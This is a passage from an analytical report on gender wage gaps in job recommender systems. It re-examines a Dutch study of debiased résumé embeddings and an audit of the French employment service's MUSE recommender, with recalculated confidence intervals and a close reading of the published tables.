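A classifier could predict gender from these embeddings with an AUC of 0.94, although the texts were anonymous. This was partly because the women and men were looking for different work. Among the women, 38 per cent were interested in administration and 2 per cent in technology, while among the men, 10 per cent were interested in administration and 22 per cent in technology. Men made up 92 per cent of the people who ticked technology. Any embedding that records what kind of work a person does will therefore also contain a lot of information about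 gender.

### Word substitution

The first debiasing method, word substitution, replaces gendered words in the training texts with neutral ones. Rus and colleagues replaced "he" and "she" with "they", for example, and "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" with "person". They did the same for a short list of Dutch words, then retrained word2vec on the altered texts and calculated new embeddings for the résumés and vacancies.

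This hardly changed how well gender could be predicted; the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.93. Removing gender markers had a much larger effect in Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys's experiment, probably because their biographies had names, pronouns and titles to remove. The Dutch résumés were already anonymous, and people seldom refer to themselves as "he" or "she" in a résumé.

The list lacked gendered job titles, such as the Dutch *secretaresse* for a female secretary. It also replaced *zijn* ("his") with *uw* (the formal "your"), but *zijn* is also the Dutch verb "to be", so the substitution would have altered many sentences that had nothing to do with gender. Rus and colleagues accept that a different or longer list might have worked better, and point to earlier research in which word substitution was effective. But they doubt that anyone could compile a complete list of the gendered words in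 résumés and vacancies, especially for several languages.

### The adversarial network

The second method, adversarial debiasing, doesn't need a list of words. Rus and colleagues used a version that Edwards and Storkey proposed in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). It has three neural networks:

- The generator takes a résumé's 300 numbers, passes them through three layers of 128 artificial neurons and produces 300 new numbers.
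- The classifier predicts from the new numbers which of the 21 industries the person ticked.
- The adversary predicts the person's gender from the same numbers.

The paper combines the generator's two aims, to help the classifier and hinder the adversary, in a single quantity to minimise:

L = α × L_cla + β × L_adv

L_cla is the classifier's error. The weights α and β determine how much each aim counts, and both were 1. The plus sign before L_adv is confusing, because minimising the adversary's error would make gender easier to predict. The formula makes sense with Edwards and Storkey's definition, in which the second term is the negative of the adversary's error. This term is the average logarithm of the probability that the adversary gives to the correct gender. It falls from about −0.105 (ln 0.9) when that probability is always 0.9 to about −0.693 (ln 0.5) when the adversary can only guess.

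Suppose the classifier's error is 0.30 and the adversary gives the correct gender a probability of 0.9. Then L is 0.30 − 0.105 = 0.195. If the generator changes its output so that the adversary can only guess, with a probability of 0.5, and the classifier's error rises to 0.35, L falls to 0.35 − 0.693 = −0.343. Training therefore pushes the generator towards the second output, which hides gender but predicts industries slightly less well. The adversary trains in the opposite direction, to raise the second term. Edwards and Storkey alternate between the two, updating the adversary on one small batch of data and the other networks on the next. The process can be unstable, so Rus and colleagues ran it five times and reported averages.

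Edwards and Storkey point out that the adversary's term alone can be trivially satisfied by giving every person the same numbers. The classifier's term prevents this, because the classifier can't distinguish people's industries from identical numbers. But it preserves only the information that helps predict industries. A nurse and a hospital director might both select healthcare, and the formula doesn't reward the generator for giving them different numbers.

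The general method has a further term that would do so, by penalising the generator if another network cannot reconstruct the original input from the new numbers. Edwards and Storkey say that developers can omit this term if they don't intend to reuse the representation for other tasks. Rus and colleagues' formula omits it, yet they did reuse the representation, to match résumés with vacancies. Only job seekers had a recorded gender and chosen industries, so the network had to learn from résumés, and the researchers then applied it to vacancies. Training never rewarded the network for placing a résumé near a suitable job.

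Adversarial debiasing also tends to leave some of the information it targets. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks on Twitter messages until the adversary did no better than chance, which for gender was about 50 per cent accuracy. They then trained a new classifier on the finished representations, and it predicted gender with 58.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.1 per cent without debiasing. They advise developers not to rely on this method to remove sensitive information.

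The Dutch network's task was harder because its two aims conflict. The new numbers can predict who is interested in technology only if they contain information that also identifies most of those people as men. After debiasing, a classifier could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.82.

### The Salary Association Test

To measure the effect on pay, Rus and colleagues devised what they call the Salary Association Test. They took 10,000 résumés, 4,827 from women and 5,173 from men, and the 23,501 vacancies from June 2020 to June 2021 that stated a salary. They then matched each résumé with the nearest vacancy by Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points:

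d(r, v) = √[(r₁ − v₁)² + (r₂ − v₂)² + … + (r₃₀₀ − v₃₀₀)²]

When a system shows each person a single job, comparing the average pay of the men's and women's matches gives the raw wage gap. Using all the data would have required calculating about 11 trillion distances, compared with 235 million for the sample.

The matching ignored where people lived and how many hours they wanted to work, and it could match several people to the same vacancy. The paper converts hourly gaps into annual ones without stating the number of hours, but its figures imply about 2,000 a year, or 38 a week, for both women and men. The annual gap is therefore a difference in full-time pay and leaves out any difference in working hours.

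### Results for the three embeddings

Each set of embeddings went through the same tests. In the industry test, statistical parity is the difference between the share of women and the share of men for whom the classifier predicts a given industry, averaged over the industries. The true positive rate is the share of people's actual choices that the classifier predicts.

| | Original | Word substitution | Adversarial |
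|---|---|---|---|
| Gender predictability (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Gender predictability (accuracy) | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| Statistical parity, industries (0 is equal) | 0.076 | 0.760 (probably 0.076) | 0.060 |
| True positive rate, industries | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Women's mean recommended pay (euros an hour) | 25.28 | 25.19 | 27.06 |
| Men's mean recommended pay (euros an hour) | 26.09 | 26.14 | 27.15 |
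| Gap in mean pay (euros an hour) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Gap in mean pay (euros a year) | 1,680 | 1,900 | 180 |
| Gap in median pay (euros an hour) | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The 0.760 must be a misprint. The paper's text describes the result as similar to the original 0.076, and averaging its figures for the 21 industries, weighted by the number of people in each, gives 0.076.

The adversarial method improved the results of all three bias tests, but by very different amounts. The AUC for predicting gender fell from 0.94 to 0.82, about a quarter of the way to chance (0.5). Statistical parity improved by 21 per cent, and the gap in mean pay shrank by 89 per cent. Someone who saw only the AUC would conclude that the debiasing had largely failed, even though it had removed most of the wage gap. With word substitution, gender became very slightly harder to predict, but the wage gap grew by 0.14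 euros an hour.

The improvement in statistical parity is less impressive than it looks. The true positive rate fell by 43 per cent, which suggests that the classifier was predicting industries for fewer people of either gender, and the rates for women and men have less room to differ when both are low. In customer service, the parity figure fell from 0.039 to 0.001, but the true positive rate fell from 0.12 to 0.01, so the classifier treated women and men almost equally because it missed almost everyone who was interested in customer service.

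### A recalculation from the published figures

Rus and colleagues report that the gap in mean pay was statistically significant for the original and word-substituted embeddings but not for the adversarial ones (p = 0.47), and conclude that debiasing "eliminated" the gap. But a substantial gap could still exist without a significant result, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The intervals below are new calculations from its published means, standard deviations and group sizes.

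The standard error of a difference between two means is

SE = √(s_w² / n_w + s_m² / n_m)

where s is the standard deviation of pay in each group and n is the number of people. For the adversarial embeddings this is √(10.14²/4,827 + 9.94²/5,173), or about 0.20 euros. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap.

| Embedding | Gap (euros an hour) | 95% interval |
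|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.43 to 1.19 |
| Word substitution | 0.95 | 0.57 to 1.33 |
| Adversarial | 0.09 | −0.30 to 0.48 |

At 2,000 hours a year, the adversarial interval runs from about 600 euros in women's favour to about 970 euros in men's favour. The data are compatible with no gap, but also with one more than half as large as the original. An ordinary t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.65, whereas the paper reports 0.47 without naming its test. Both p-values lead to the same conclusion.

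The 0.72 euro fall in the gap is nevertheless probably real. Its interval is 0.17 to 1.27 euros if one treats the two sets of matches as independent. That interval is probably too wide, because both sets used the same résumés, and people with well-paid matches in one would tend to have them in the other.

The rise of 0.14 euros after word substitution, by contrast, is within the range of chance. On the same assumption, its interval is −0.40 to 0.68 euros. The rise would be significant only if the pay of a person's two matches had a correlation above about 0.93, which is unlikely because the researchers had retrained the whole embedding and each person got only one vacancy. The results therefore show that word substitution didn't noticeably reduce the wage gap, but not that it made the gap worse.

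These intervals are approximate. Averaging over five runs may have made the adversarial estimate more precise than the calculation assumes, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs differed. The intervals should be wider if the recommender gave many people the same few vacancies, because the sample then contains less independent information than 10,000 separate matches.

With the original embeddings, the median woman's match paid only 0.22 euros an hour less than the median man's, compared with a gap of 0.81 euros between the means. Much of the gap in the means must therefore come from outside the middle of the distribution, probably from the best-paid vacancies, which went to men more often. After adversarial debiasing, the median gap rose slightly to 0.33 euros. The medians also have sampling errors, probably about as large as those of the means, so this increase is not evidence that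 debiasing harmed the typical woman. But the 89 per cent reduction applies only to the mean gap, and the paper reports no comparable reduction in the median gap.

### Gaps within industries

The paper also gives average pay for women and men in each industry, which is enough to calculate a rough conditional gap. Rus and colleagues say that women and men in the same industry should ideally get similar pay. Some of their figures are below, where a positive gap favours men. The margins of error are again a new calculation, and assume that the sample had the same mix of industries as the full dataset and that pay varied about as much within each industry as overall.

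| Industry | Original gap (euros an hour) | Adversarial gap (euros an hour) | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 3.90 | 0.19 | ±2.4 |
| Financial/accounting | 3.64 | 1.42 | ±1.5 |
| Administration/secretarial | 1.44 | −0.04 | ±1.0 |
| Automation/internet | 0.24 | −1.50 | ±2.2 |
| Technology | −1.42 | 0.00 | ±2.0 |
| Security/defence/police | −2.03 | 0.93 | ±2.3 |
| Education/research/science | −1.39 | 1.41 | ±1.2 |

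The size of the gap, regardless of which gender was ahead, shrank in 16 industries by an average of 2,160 euros a year and grew in the other five by an average of 780 euros. In some industries, the gap reversed. In security, for example, women's matches paid 2.03 euros more than men's before debiasing and 0.93 euros less afterwards. The sample included only about 100 women from that industry, so the reversal could be due to chance.

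The result for education is harder to explain by chance, since both gaps are larger than their margins of error. Men's average pay rose from 27.43 to 29.07 euros, while women's fell from 28.82 to 27.66. Education was the only industry in which women's average pay fell. Rus and colleagues count it as a strength of the method that average pay rose for both women and men, which is true overall but not in education.

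If the true gap had been zero in every industry, sampling error would have produced gaps of about 0.60 euros in average size. The average size was 1.43 euros with the original embeddings and 0.70 after adversarial debiasing. Most of the remaining differences between industries could therefore be noise, which supports the paper's claim that the method did more than make large gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

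The industry figures also help to explain how the wage gap could shrink so much while gender stayed so predictable. With the original embeddings, the average gap within industries, weighted by the number of people in each, was 0.81 euros, the same as the raw gap. This average is approximate because it counts people once for every industry they ticked. But it suggests that nearly all of the raw gap came from differences between the matches of women and men who had ticked the same industry, and almost none from their different choices of industry. Women were less common in well-paid management, for example, but also in poorly paid production work.

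An embedding could thus keep the information about industries, and with it much of the information about gender, without producing a wage gap. This resembles the geometric example in which gender was perfectly predictable but didn't affect the ranking. Here gender would still be related to the kind of job a person sees, but not to its average pay. In a labour market where the industries women choose pay less, the same embedding would leave a raw wage gap.

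After debiasing, the weighted average wage gap within industries was 0.24 euros, a reduction of about 70 per cent rather than 89. Sampling error makes the two reductions hard to distinguish.

Counting the industries where the wage gap narrowed can mislead. Word substitution narrowed the gap in 13 industries and widened it in seven, but the overall gap grew. In six of the 13, the original gap favoured women, so narrowing it made women worse off relative to men.

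### Whether the matches were still relevant

A recommender that picks vacancies at random has no expected wage gap either, so the result is only useful if the debiased matches were still suitable. Rus and colleagues couldn't calculate recall at k, because they had no records linking résumés to the jobs people applied for or got.

The average pay of all 23,501 vacancies would help show whether the debiased recommendations resemble random matching, which would give both women and men roughly that average. If the average were 27.10 euros, random matching would produce almost exactly the debiased results of 27.06 euros for women and 27.15 for men. Pay would then have risen for both groups because the original matches paid less than the average vacancy and debiasing moved them towards it. If the average were 24 euros, random matching couldn't explain the results. The paper doesn't report the average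 and gives no other explanation for the rise. The network received no information about pay during training.

The industry figures rule out completely random matching, which would give people in every industry about the same average wage. After debiasing, women interested in management still got jobs averaging 30.66 euros an hour, compared with 24.39 for women interested in production work. The standard deviation of the 21 industry averages did fall by about a quarter, from 2.47 to 1.89 euros for women and from 2.73 to 2.01 for men. If a random quarter of the matches had become arbitrary and the rest had stayed the same, the gender gap would also have fallen by about a quarter, from 0.81 to 0.61 euros, but it fell by much more.

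The published figures cannot rule out that matching became close to random within each industry. The training objective rewarded the generator for keeping only information about industries, so the generator could have lost the information that distinguishes junior from senior jobs. Pay differences between industries would then remain, but the gaps within industries, which made up nearly all of the raw gap, would disappear.

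In the legal industry, women's average recommended wage rose from 24.89 to 28.82 euros after debiasing, while men's barely changed, from 28.79 to 29.01. Perhaps the original system had matched female lawyers with secretarial jobs because of their wording, and debiasing corrected this. Or perhaps many of the women were legal secretaries, and the debiased system matched them with lawyers' jobs that they couldn't get. The wage gap closes in both cases, but the women benefit only in the first. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the jobs suited the people's qualifications.

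### The authors' defence and the limits they state

Rus and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate the quality of the recommendations. As indirect evidence, they cite the accuracy of the industry classifier, which was 0.90 before adversarial debiasing and 0.89 after. They take this as a sign that the embeddings kept the information that matters for finding a job.

An accuracy of 0.89 is weak evidence, however, because most people tick only a few industries. The 904,576 job seekers made 2,052,930 choices, an average of about 2.3 out of 21 industries each. A program that always answered "no" would therefore have an accuracy of 0.89. If the overall accuracy counts all 21 answers equally, the debiased classifier did no better than this program, and the original did only slightly better.

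With the original embeddings, the paper's accuracies for single industries range from 0.68 to 0.85, so no weighted average of them could equal the overall accuracy of 0.90. The paper must have calculated the two kinds of figure differently. The single-industry figures may be AUCs, which the authors say they also used. If so, they support the authors' case better than the overall figure does, because debiasing lowered them by no more than 0.02. Nearly all the information about industries would then have survived, and the true positive rate would have fallen mainly because the classifier predicted "yes" less often. Even then, the test would show only that the embeddings still distinguished people's industries, not that they distinguished skills or seniority.

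The true positive rate fell in every industry, and in the legal industry it fell from 0.45 to 0.09. Rus and colleagues conclude that the recall of the recommendations would probably fall too. They regard the trade-off as acceptable and say that developers can adjust it by changing α and β. A larger β would hide more gender information but make industry predictions less accurate. They tested only α = β = 1, so the paper doesn't show how the wage gap would change with other weights.

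Their main claim is that the adversarial method improved results on the embedding tests and "also improved fairness in a real application". This answers Gonen and Goldberg's objection that debiasing can hide bias without removing it. The claim has some force because the résumés and vacancies were real, and the network received no information about pay during training, so the smaller wage gap cannot be a result of optimising for the test. Nearly all earlier studies of adversarial debiasing had used only public benchmark datasets.

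But this was a simulation that matched old résumés with old vacancies, and no job seeker saw the results. The matching rule, which gave each person the single nearest vacancy, was much simpler than a commercial recommender that combines text with location, working hours and past clicks. The paper says that a more complex system might be preferable if data on actual matches were available. The smaller gap in this test shows that debiased embeddings can support recommendations with more equal pay. Whether people would get better jobs also depends on whether they apply for the recommended ones and employers hire them.

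The researchers also note that they tested only word2vec averages, and that they used a single split of the data into training and validation sets because repeating the analysis with other splits would have taken too long and cost too much. They expect the results to be representative because the dataset is large. Its size helps more with the embedding tests, which used hundreds of thousands of résumés, than with the wage gap, which was measured on a sample of 10,000.

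Rus and colleagues' slides on the work list evaluating the quality of the matches first under future research. In October 2022, Schoenmacker also thought this still needed to be evaluated. DutchNews.nl reported that it was not yet known whether the system was good at matching people with jobs, and that the company planned to start a trial the following year.

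## The French public employment service: separating job preferences from gender

The French public employment service has records that link job seekers to the vacancies they filled, so Bied and colleagues could check whether a recommender suggested jobs that people could get. Rus and colleagues could not check this for their debiased system. The service also asks people what kind of job they want, so the researchers could compare women and men with the same stated preferences. They audited MUSE (MUlti-head Sparse E-recruitment), a recommender they had developed with the service, then called Pôle emploi and now France Travail. The service was not using MUSE to issue recommendations, so the audit describes what the system would have shown people.

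### How MUSE ranks vacancies

The data cover the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region from 2019 to mid-2022 and include 1.2 million job seekers, 2.2 million vacancies and 285,992 hires. The researchers trained MUSE on 85 per cent of the weeks and tested it on the rest, which contained 44,277 hires. They trained it on hires rather than applications because a hire shows that both the job seeker and the employer were interested.

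MUSE turns each job seeker's search criteria, qualifications, work history and résumé into 483 numbers. The service records gender, but the researchers did not give it to MUSE.

The system works in two stages. Bied, Nathan and colleagues, in *Toward Job Recommendation for All*, explain that the first stage has separate embeddings for skills, for geography and for everything else, and adds up the three similarities to get a score s. Each training example consists of a job seeker x, the vacancy y that hired them and another vacancy y′. Training reduces the quantity

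max(0, s(x, y′) − s(x, y) + η)

where η is a margin. With a margin of 1, if the actual job scores 5.0 and the other vacancy 4.5, the quantity is 0.5. It reaches zero once the actual job leads by at least 1. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward the system for ranking the wrong job first.)

The first stage is fast enough to score every vacancy, and it keeps the 1,000 highest-scoring ones for each person. For about 18 per cent of hires, the job the person took is not among them, so the second stage cannot recommend it. The second stage re-ranks the 1,000 with a neural network that estimates the probability of a hire. It uses details that would take too long to calculate for every vacancy, such as the distance between the person's home and the job.

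In the audited version, recall at 20 was 36.6 per cent for women and 33.3 per cent for men. Bied and colleagues suggest that women's choices are easier to predict because women give more weight to distance.

### Gaps in the top recommendation

The main audit examined the top recommendation for each of the 358,682 people who were registered as job seekers in one week of April 2022. The researchers compared the jobs recommended to women and men on pay and six other characteristics. "Fit" is the share of five search criteria (travel, occupation, wage, contract and hours) that the job meets. An occupation counts as male-dominated if women make up less than 20 per cent of the people looking for work in it.

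The figures below are women's average minus men's, so a negative wage gap means women's recommended jobs pay less. Pay is measured in natural logarithms, so small differences are close to percentage differences. A gap of −0.023 means that women's recommended jobs pay about 2.3 per cent less, or 28 cents an hour on a job that pays 12 euros.

| | All job seekers, raw gap | Comparable job seekers, raw gap | Comparable job seekers, conditional gap |
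|---|---|---|---|
| Log wage | −0.023 | −0.016 | −0.004 |
| Hours a week | −2.93 | −1.96 | −0.38 |
| Permanent contract (percentage points) | −4.0 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Male-dominated occupation (percentage points) | −41.1 | −21.9 | −3.3 |
| Executive position (percentage points) | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Distance from home (km) | −0.47 | −0.23 | +0.40 |
| Fit with search criteria (0 to 1) | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

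All of these gaps are statistically significant. MUSE's recommendations fit women's stated criteria slightly less well than men's, but its recall was higher for women, so which group it serves better depends on the measure of quality.

### Estimating the conditional gap

The conditional gap comes from a model of the recommended job:

Y = μ(Z) + τG + ε

Y is a characteristic of the job, such as its log wage. Z is the person's stated search criteria and qualifications, including the lowest wage they would accept, the occupation, contract and hours they want, their longest acceptable commute, their experience and their skills. G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. μ(Z) is the average Y for men with a given Z, and ε is the remaining variation. The aim is to estimate τ, the average Y for women minus the average Y for men with the same Z.

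This requires women and men with similar values of Z, which economists call common support. Bied and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate each person's probability of being a woman from their search and qualifications. It was right about 88 per cent of the time. They then dropped everyone with a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, which removed about a third of the job seekers. Most of the fields this excluded are probably ones where nearly everyone is the same gender. Dropping these people reduced the raw wage gap from 0.023 to 0.016.

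Z contains too many variables to sort the remaining 234,145 people into identical groups. The researchers used double machine learning instead, which makes two predictions from Z and compares the errors:

1. One model predicts the characteristic of the recommended job from Z, without using gender.
2. Another model predicts the probability that the person is a woman from Z.
3. For each person, the researchers subtract the predictions from the actual values. To prevent the models from memorising people, each prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that person.
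4. A regression of the errors in the job characteristic on the errors in gender gives τ.

Suppose women make up 60 per cent of the people with a certain Z, and MUSE recommends jobs at 11.96 euros an hour to the women and 12.06 to the men. If gender is coded as 1 for women and 0 for men, the predictions for this group are the averages, 0.6 for gender and 12 euros for pay. The errors are the differences from these predictions, which are 0.4 and −0.04 euros for a woman and −0.6 and 0.06 euros for a man. From a man to a woman, the gender error rises by 1 and the pay error falls by 0.10 euros, so τ is −0.10 euros.

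If the gap varies between kinds of work, this method's estimate mainly reflects the gap in fields where both women and men look for work. A person's weight in the estimate is on average p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the person is a woman. The weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.05 when p is 0.05.

### The Oaxaca decomposition

Economists often divide a pay gap into an explained and an unexplained part, using a method named after Ronald Oaxaca. If the recommended wage depends on Z in a linear way, with coefficients γ₁ for women and γ₀ for men, the raw gap is

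raw gap = γ₀ × (women's average Z − men's average Z) + (γ₁ − γ₀) × women's average Z

The part before the plus sign is the gap that would arise if the system treated everyone as it treats men, and only their searches and qualifications differed. The rest is the unexplained part, which corresponds to τ. (If Z includes a constant, the formula also covers a fixed difference between women and men.)

For example, suppose MUSE recommends jobs at 13 euros an hour to men who want full-time work and at 12 euros to other men. For women the figures are 12.90 and 11.90 euros. If 90 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women want full-time work, the men's average is 12.90 euros and the women's is 12.50, a raw gap of −0.40 euros. The difference in how many want full-time work explains 1 euro × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.30 euros. The unexplained part is −0.10 euros, a quarter of the raw gap.

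An unexplained gap can arise without MUSE using gender directly. A woman and a man with identical data would get identical recommendations, so the gap must come from data outside Z that differ between women and men, or from effects of Z that the statistical models missed. Besides Z, MUSE received the number of children, past spells of unemployment, the text of the résumé and the obstacles that the service thought might delay a return to work. Some of this information may be relevant to a person's suitability for a job. For instance, a résumé can describe experience that the fields in Z do not capture.

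### How much of the wage gap the controls explain

Bied and colleagues state that 17 per cent of the wage gap remains unexplained. They divided the conditional gap of 0.004, which covers only comparable job seekers, by the raw gap of 0.023 for all job seekers. In *Équité dans les recommandations d'emploi*, slides for a presentation at the French labour ministry's statistics department, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2023) instead divided by 0.016, the raw gap for comparable job seekers, and got 25 per cent. This is the better comparison because both gaps describe the same people.

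Even that share depends on the models used for the two predictions. The main results use random forests, which average many decision trees. An appendix repeats the analysis with XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, and with lasso, a form of linear regression.

| Prediction model | Conditional log wage gap | Unexplained share of the 0.016 | Conditional gap in hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
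| Random forest | −0.004 | 25% | −0.38 |
| Lasso | −0.006 | 38% | −0.46 |
| XGBoost | −0.010 | 63% | −1.03 |

All three models recommend jobs to women that pay less and have shorter hours than the jobs they recommend to men. Bied and colleagues call the results robust, but only the direction is consistent, as the size of the wage gap varies by a factor of 2.5 between models. The team's other 2023 paper, *Toward Job Recommendation for All*, analysed a version of MUSE with higher recall and also found that it recommended lower-paid jobs to women. The raw log wage gap was −0.007 and the conditional gap was −0.006, so the controls explained little of it.

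There is therefore good evidence that MUSE recommends slightly lower-paid jobs to women than to men with the same stated search criteria, but only weak evidence on how much of the raw gap those criteria explain. The conditional gap is small in money terms, since estimates of 0.4 to 1 per cent amount to 5 to 12 cents on an hourly wage of 12 euros. Many of the service's job seekers look for work near the minimum wage, which leaves little room for pay to differ.

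### Comparison with hires and applications

Bied and colleagues compared MUSE's recommendations with the jobs the same people got and the jobs they applied for, to find out whether MUSE widened existing gender gaps. Hires depend on the choices of both job seekers and employers, while applications depend mostly on job seekers, so a recommender that showed larger gender gaps than the applications might be copying employers' bias.

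The analysis of hires covers 25,783 people, and the analysis of applications covers the 12,515 of them whose applications were on record. All the gaps in the table are conditional on Z.

| Women minus men | Actual hires | Recommendations to the same people | Actual applications | Recommendations to the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log wage | −0.010 | −0.005 | −0.012 | −0.011 |
| Hours a week | −1.11 | −0.70 | −1.18 | −0.68 |
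| Permanent contract (percentage points) | −3.4 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| Male-dominated occupation (percentage points) | −14.1 | −5.8 | −14.2 | −6.7 |
| Distance from home (km) | −1.72 | +0.54 | −4.34 | +0.52 |
| Fit with search criteria (0 to 1) | −0.019 | −0.022 | −0.029 | −0.025 |

Bied and colleagues conclude that MUSE doesn't increase existing inequalities and that it reduces those in hours and occupation. For wages, the difference between the gaps in recommendations and applications was 0.002, with a p-value of 0.559. A 95 per cent interval calculated for this report from those figures runs from about −0.005 to 0.009, so the wage gap could be half a per cent larger in recommendations than in applications.

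They also write that the gaps in recommendations match those in applications for everything except hours and occupation, but their table contradicts this for distance. Women applied for jobs an average of 4.3 kilometres closer to home than comparable men did, but MUSE's top recommendations for women were half a kilometre farther from home than the men's. The paper reports only averages, so a few men who applied for very distant jobs could account for much of the gap in applications. Still, the jobs recommended to women paid less than those recommended to comparable men and were no closer to home.

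Matching the existing gap is also a modest standard, because MUSE learned from past hires. If employers had turned women down for well-paid jobs, a recommender that repeated that pattern exactly would pass this test.

### Adversarial debiasing with four penalty weights

Bied and colleagues then trained MUSE against an adversary, as in the Dutch experiment. A weight, λ, sets how heavily the adversary's success at predicting gender counts against MUSE. They tried four values of λ and measured the gaps for the hired job seekers with common support, so the raw wage gap starts at −0.012 rather than −0.023, the gap for all job seekers. They measured recall and the adversary's accuracy on all hired job seekers in the test data.

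| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary's accuracy | not reported | 85.0% | 78.4% | 57.3% | 53.0% |
| Recall at 20 | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.335 |
| Recall at 20, women | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.361 | 0.356 | 0.348 |
| Recall at 20, men | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.329 | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| Raw log wage gap | −0.012 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
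| Conditional log wage gap | −0.005 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Raw gap in hours a week | −1.94 | −0.35 | −0.34 | −0.32 | −0.31 |
| Raw gap in permanent contracts (percentage points) | −5.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −1.1 |
| Raw gap in male-dominated occupations (percentage points) | −23.6 | −4.5 | −4.4 | −4.5 | −4.7 |

With the smallest weight, 0.001, the adversary could still predict gender with 85 per cent accuracy, but the raw wage gap had almost disappeared. Larger weights hid gender much better but did not narrow the wage gap any further. A developer who relied on the wage gap would therefore stop at 0.001 instead of choosing the weight of 1 that gender predictability would favour, and recall@20 would be about 1.1 percentage points higher.

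From λ = 0 to λ = 1, recall fell by 1.8 percentage points for women and 1.3 for men. Among the 22,291 women and 19,496 men in the test, about 400 women and 250 men no longer had their actual job in their top 20 recommendations. Bied and colleagues say that women bear most of the loss, but they do not test the half-point difference between the groups, which could be due to chance. Recall may also have fallen partly because the system recommended jobs that women used to miss out on.

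### Why some gaps remained

After debiasing, women's recommended jobs still had shorter hours, were less often permanent and were less often in male-dominated occupations. One likely reason is that the researchers debiased only the second stage. The first stage still chose the 1,000 vacancies, and those may differ between women and men. If 25 per cent of the vacancies selected for men and 20 per cent of those selected for women were in male-dominated occupations, a gap of 5 percentage points would remain even if the second stage picked at random. This would also explain why the gaps stayed the same as λ rose, since λ doesn't affect the first stage. The average pay and mix of occupations in the 1,000 vacancies would help to test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report them.

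The adversary may also have been too weak to detect all the gender information. Its final accuracy of 53 per cent was no better than always predicting "woman", because 53.3 per cent of the people in the test were women. But Elazar and Goldberg showed that a new classifier can find gender information an adversary has missed, and Bied and colleagues did not train one. Still, the first stage is a more convincing explanation for the remaining gaps than a weak adversary. If gender information left in the second stage had caused them, they should have narrowed at least somewhat as the adversary's accuracy fell from 85 to 53 per cent.

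The published figures are also puzzling. Without debiasing, the raw gap in distance was 0.208 kilometres with a p-value of 0.043, which implies a standard error of about 0.10 kilometres. With a weight of 1, the gap was 0.046 kilometres with a p-value of 0.020, which implies a standard error of about 0.02 kilometres. The people were the same, so the distances of their recommended jobs must have varied only about a fifth as much as they did without debiasing. Such a large change is hard to reconcile with the slight fall in recall.

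The raw gaps in hours, contracts, occupations and fit also shrank by similar factors, between 4.6 and 5.6, as soon as the researchers added the penalty. They may have calculated the outcomes differently for the debiased versions, for example on another scale or as an average over many vacancies per person. If so, debiasing reduced these gaps much less than the table suggests. The wage gap shrank by more than a factor of 5, so part of that reduction would probably remain. Comparisons among the four weights are more reliable than comparisons with λ = 0, because the standard errors for the raw gap in distance are about the same at all four weights.

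### Which gap is unfair

Bied and colleagues say in their slides that recommendations can fairly differ by gender if the differences match people's preferences, and that the conditional gap is the unfair part. A public employment service exists to help people find work they want. If a woman asks for a job near home and the system recommends distant jobs with higher pay, the recommendations don't match her request, and she may stop reading them.

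*Gender Differences in Job Search* (Le Barbanchon, Rathelot and Roulet, 2020) shows that such preferences exist and estimates their effect on pay. When people register as unemployed in France, they must state the lowest wage and the longest commute they would accept. The study used about 320,000 spells of unemployment that began between 2006 and 2012. Women stated a lowest wage that was 4 per cent lower, and a longest commute that was 14 per cent shorter, than men with similar previous jobs and local opportunities. In their next jobs, women earned 4 per cent less an hour than these men and had commutes 12 per cent shorter.

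The researchers combined these answers with the jobs people later took to estimate how much extra pay would make up for a longer commute. For each extra hour of commuting, men required 80 per cent of their gross hourly wage and women 98 per cent. A man earning 12 euros an hour would therefore need at least 3.20 euros more a day to accept 20 more minutes of daily travel, and a woman on the same wage would need at least 3.92 euros.

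Employers' behaviour could also produce this pattern if women expected distant employers to reject them. Le Barbanchon and colleagues checked this with data on about three million applications. Employers were less likely to hire applicants who lived farther away, but the effect was not significantly stronger for women. Most of the difference in commuting therefore seems to come from job seekers.

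But preferences about commuting explain only a small part of the difference in pay. In the study's model, they account for a wage difference of about 0.5 per cent, or 14 per cent of the gap that remained after controls. They also poorly explain MUSE's conditional wage gap, because MUSE recommended jobs farther from home to women than to comparable men.

Controlling for the lowest acceptable wage is more contentious, since women may ask for less only because they expect employers to offer them less. If a recommender follows such requests, a woman who asks for 4 per cent less than a comparable man sees jobs that pay 4 per cent less, yet the gap after controlling for the lowest acceptable wage is zero.

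Commuting preferences can reflect inequality too. The gender gap in the longest acceptable commute was 8 per cent among single people without children and 24 per cent among married people with children. A mother may prefer a short commute, or she may need one because she collects the children from school. Le Barbanchon and colleagues take no position on whether the difference comes from individual preferences or from constraints within the household.

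Bied and colleagues recognise that social norms can shape job preferences. A diagram in their slides labels the link from gender to search criteria "social construct, preferences". In their paper, they add that a policymaker might consider it unfair to pass on differences that result from social norms, and might therefore want equal recommendations for men and women.

Using applications instead of stated criteria doesn't settle the matter. In the model in their paper's appendix, a person applies if the gain from the job is large enough to justify the effort:

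gain from the job ≥ cost of applying / perceived chance of success

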